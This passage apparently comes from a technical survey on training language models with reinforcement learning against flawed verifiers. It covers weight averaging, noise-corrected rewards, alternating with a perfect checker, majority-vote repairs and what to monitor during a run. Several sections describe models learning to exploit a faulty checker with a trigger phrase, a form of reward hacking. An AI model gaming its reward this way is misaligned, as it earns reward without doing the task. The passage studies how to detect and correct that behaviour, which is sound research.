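Narrowing can begin before reinforcement learning does. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on worked mathematics solutions and found that accuracy kept rising with more passes over the data, while pass@k peaked early and then fell. Their remedy is to average the weights of an early checkpoint w_0 and a late one w_t:

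w = ½ w_0 + ½ w_t

The averaged model had the late checkpoint's accuracy or better and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k.

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern by looking at accuracy on each problem. If a model solves problem x on a share ρ_x of attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ_x)^k. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@4 of 94%. One that solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10% has the same average accuracy but a pass@4 of 67%. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy but made accuracy more uneven across problems. Sampling at a higher temperature reduced the unevenness but caused more errors, whereas averaging the weights reduced both.

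It is unclear why averaging weights does this. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model doesn't simply give half of its answers in each checkpoint's style.

Averaging requires almost nothing beyond storing a checkpoint. When then trained with GRPO, the averaged models reached higher accuracy with less data than models started from an early or a late checkpoint. But averaging adds no information about which answers are right, and the model can still collapse or exploit a faulty verifier during later training.

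### Correcting for known error rates

The next measures act on the reward. If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, Cai and colleagues show that one can recover the true reward on average. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

r̂ = (r − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the denominator is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.143, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. A correct answer passes 90% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.

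The correction divides by Youden's J, which is small for a poor verifier, so the corrected rewards become very large. With 50% false positives and 40% false negatives, they are +5 and −5, even though each verdict carries almost no information.

GRPO also cancels the correction if one applies it before normalising the rewards. In a group of eight with two accepted answers, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.619, so an accepted answer gets an advantage of (1.143 − 0.071)/0.619 = +1.73, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the loss, in place of the normalised advantages.

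The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It multiplies the update by FN for an accepted answer and by FN − 1 for a rejected one. In the example, where FN is 0.1, these multipliers are +0.1 and −0.9. The average multiplier is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers.

One way to estimate the false negative rate (FN) during training is to send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose a checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 200, and the model overturns 3 of 20 sampled rejections. At that rate, about 30 of the 200 rejected answers are correct, so the checker has rejected about 30 of 130 correct answers, or 23%. The estimate assumes that every accepted answer is correct and that the small model's verdicts are reliable.

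Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training on mathematics and came close to training without noise. They also report that the forward correction was more stable when there were many errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates how often rewards are flipped and corrects for it.

It is less clear what these corrections repair. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in learning rate, and the algebra largely supports this. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged. In expectation, the backward correction therefore only divides the original reward by J, and the forward weights, which equal the original reward minus the constant 1 − FN, change nothing. If J is positive, the expected update already pointed in the right direction without correction. The gains must come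 from faster learning, less noise or the absence of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The forward version may also preserve variety, because nearly all of its weight falls on rejected answers, and Jin and colleagues found that training only on tokens without positive advantages kept entropy high.

A real change of direction would require J to be negative. Cai and colleagues exclude that case, but the backward formula still works there. With 60% false positives and 50% false negatives, accepted answers get −4 and rejected ones +6, so the average reward is again 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The forward version would keep reinforcing wrong answers, and an ordinary KL penalty would only limit how far the policy moved towards them.

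Neither correction removes a systematic false positive. In the earlier "python" example, the checker accepted 12% of wrong answers and every correct one. The backward correction changes an accepted answer's reward to 0.88/0.88 = 1, so the trigger still gets the same reward.

### Alternating with a trusted verifier

An accurate verifier may be impractical to use at every step but practical to use occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their decimal sums by alternating the flawed checker with a perfect one. Where the flaw had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker for one step in ten repaired most of the damage, so training was only delayed. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required the perfect checker for half of the steps.

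The average rewards may explain this. If a share s of steps use the perfect checker, an answer that uses the trigger instead of doing the sum earns 1 − s on average, while an honest attempt earns its accuracy. Honest arithmetic therefore earns more only when its accuracy exceeds 1 − s. That threshold is 90% if one step in ten uses the perfect checker, which is about the best accuracy these models ever achieved, and 50% if one step in two does.

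The best policy under this mixture uses the trigger and gets the sum right, and in most cases the models learned to do both. The flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, so the model eventually learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker. When one step in ten uses it, a 500-step run contains only 50 such steps.

Alternation therefore corrects the direction of learning without removing the habit that exploits the flaw. This is harmless if the habit is opening with "Certainly!" but could matter if the habit is objectionable in itself. Alternation also doesn't preserve variety, since one correct mode can take over even with a perfect verifier.

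### Keeping a vote from reinforcing a mistake

Majority voting has no trusted verifier to alternate with, so repairs have to improve the vote, skip it or limit its effect. In the earlier example, a wrong answer had 40% of rollouts and the right one 35%, so the wrong answer would win the vote.

A tool can improve the vote by adding information that the policy doesn't have. Suppose that in every 100 rollouts, 35 give the right answer and 40 give the most common wrong one. A program repeats the calculations in each rollout and confirms 60% of the right answers but only 20% of those wrong ones. If only confirmed answers count, the right answer wins by 21 to 8. But if the mistake is in the equation the model set up, the calculations will be consistent and the program might confirm 60% of both. The wrong answer then still wins, by 24 to 21.

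Skipping weak votes takes fewer resources. If training ignores questions on which no answer reaches 50%, this one produces no update, so the wrong answer isn't reinforced. The rule also discards useful votes, such as one in which the right answer has 40% and no wrong answer has more than 15%. Requiring a clear lead over the second-placed answer would separate the two cases, since the wrong answer leads by 5 points in the first and the right answer leads by at least 25 in the second. But neither test catches a confident mistake, so the wrong answer passes both once it reaches 76%.

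A third approach protects minority answers during what Lin and colleagues call the extinction window, for example by exempting the second-placed answer from penalties. On this question, an ordinary update with a step size of 1 cuts the right answer's share from 35% to 29%. With the exemption, it still falls to 32% because the leading answer's growing share reduces it. This protection gives the vote more time to change, but when the majority is right, it also gives wrong minority answers more time.

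### What to monitor during a run

The most useful measurement is true accuracy on a small held-out set of questions with trusted answers. It would have exposed the "python" collapse within a few dozen steps, while the logged reward was still rising. But with one answer to each of 200 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a slow decline can go unnoticed for a long time. A plateau is ambiguous, because either a flawed reward or a model at its limit can cause it. Accuracy can also keep rising while the policy loses all but one correct method.

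Measuring the verifier's error rates separately for each format, method or common phrase shows whether the policy is learning to exploit it. In the "python" example, the overall false-positive rate was low even though the rate for answers with the trigger was 100%. Regular checks of accepted answers can find such a pattern early. If a trigger appears in 1% of rollouts and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, about 5% of accepted answers contain the trigger, and a sample of 50 has a 91% chance of including at least one. These checks fail if the person or program doing them makes the same mistakes as the verifier. They would also have missed the decline in Zhao and colleagues' eight-pass run, where a worse style took over even though the reward was accurate.

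The shares of different modes reveal that kind of takeover. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem and measured the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the texts were in meaning. These measures can differ. For example, a run may lose its second method long before its wording becomes repetitive. But mode shares don't show whether the dominant mode is right. Totals over a whole dataset can also mislead, as they would have in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment. They can mislead in the other direction too, because a policy that gives one fixed answer to each question may look varied across the dataset.

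Pass@k on the trusted questions shows whether the policy can still find correct answers that it rarely gives. It detects growing errors poorly, because if accuracy on a problem falls from 60% to 20%, pass@64 stays above 99.99%. It is also of little use on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options finds the correct answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

Average pass@k can stay level while a model loses some problems and gains others. *The Choice of Divergence* therefore also measures the keep rate, which is the share of problems the original model solved within eight attempts that the trained model still solves. It was about 85% for models trained without a KL penalty or with reverse KL. Some of the 15% loss may be due to chance. If the original model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, it has a 57% chance of solving it again in another eight, so a fair comparison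 would use a second set of samples from the original model.
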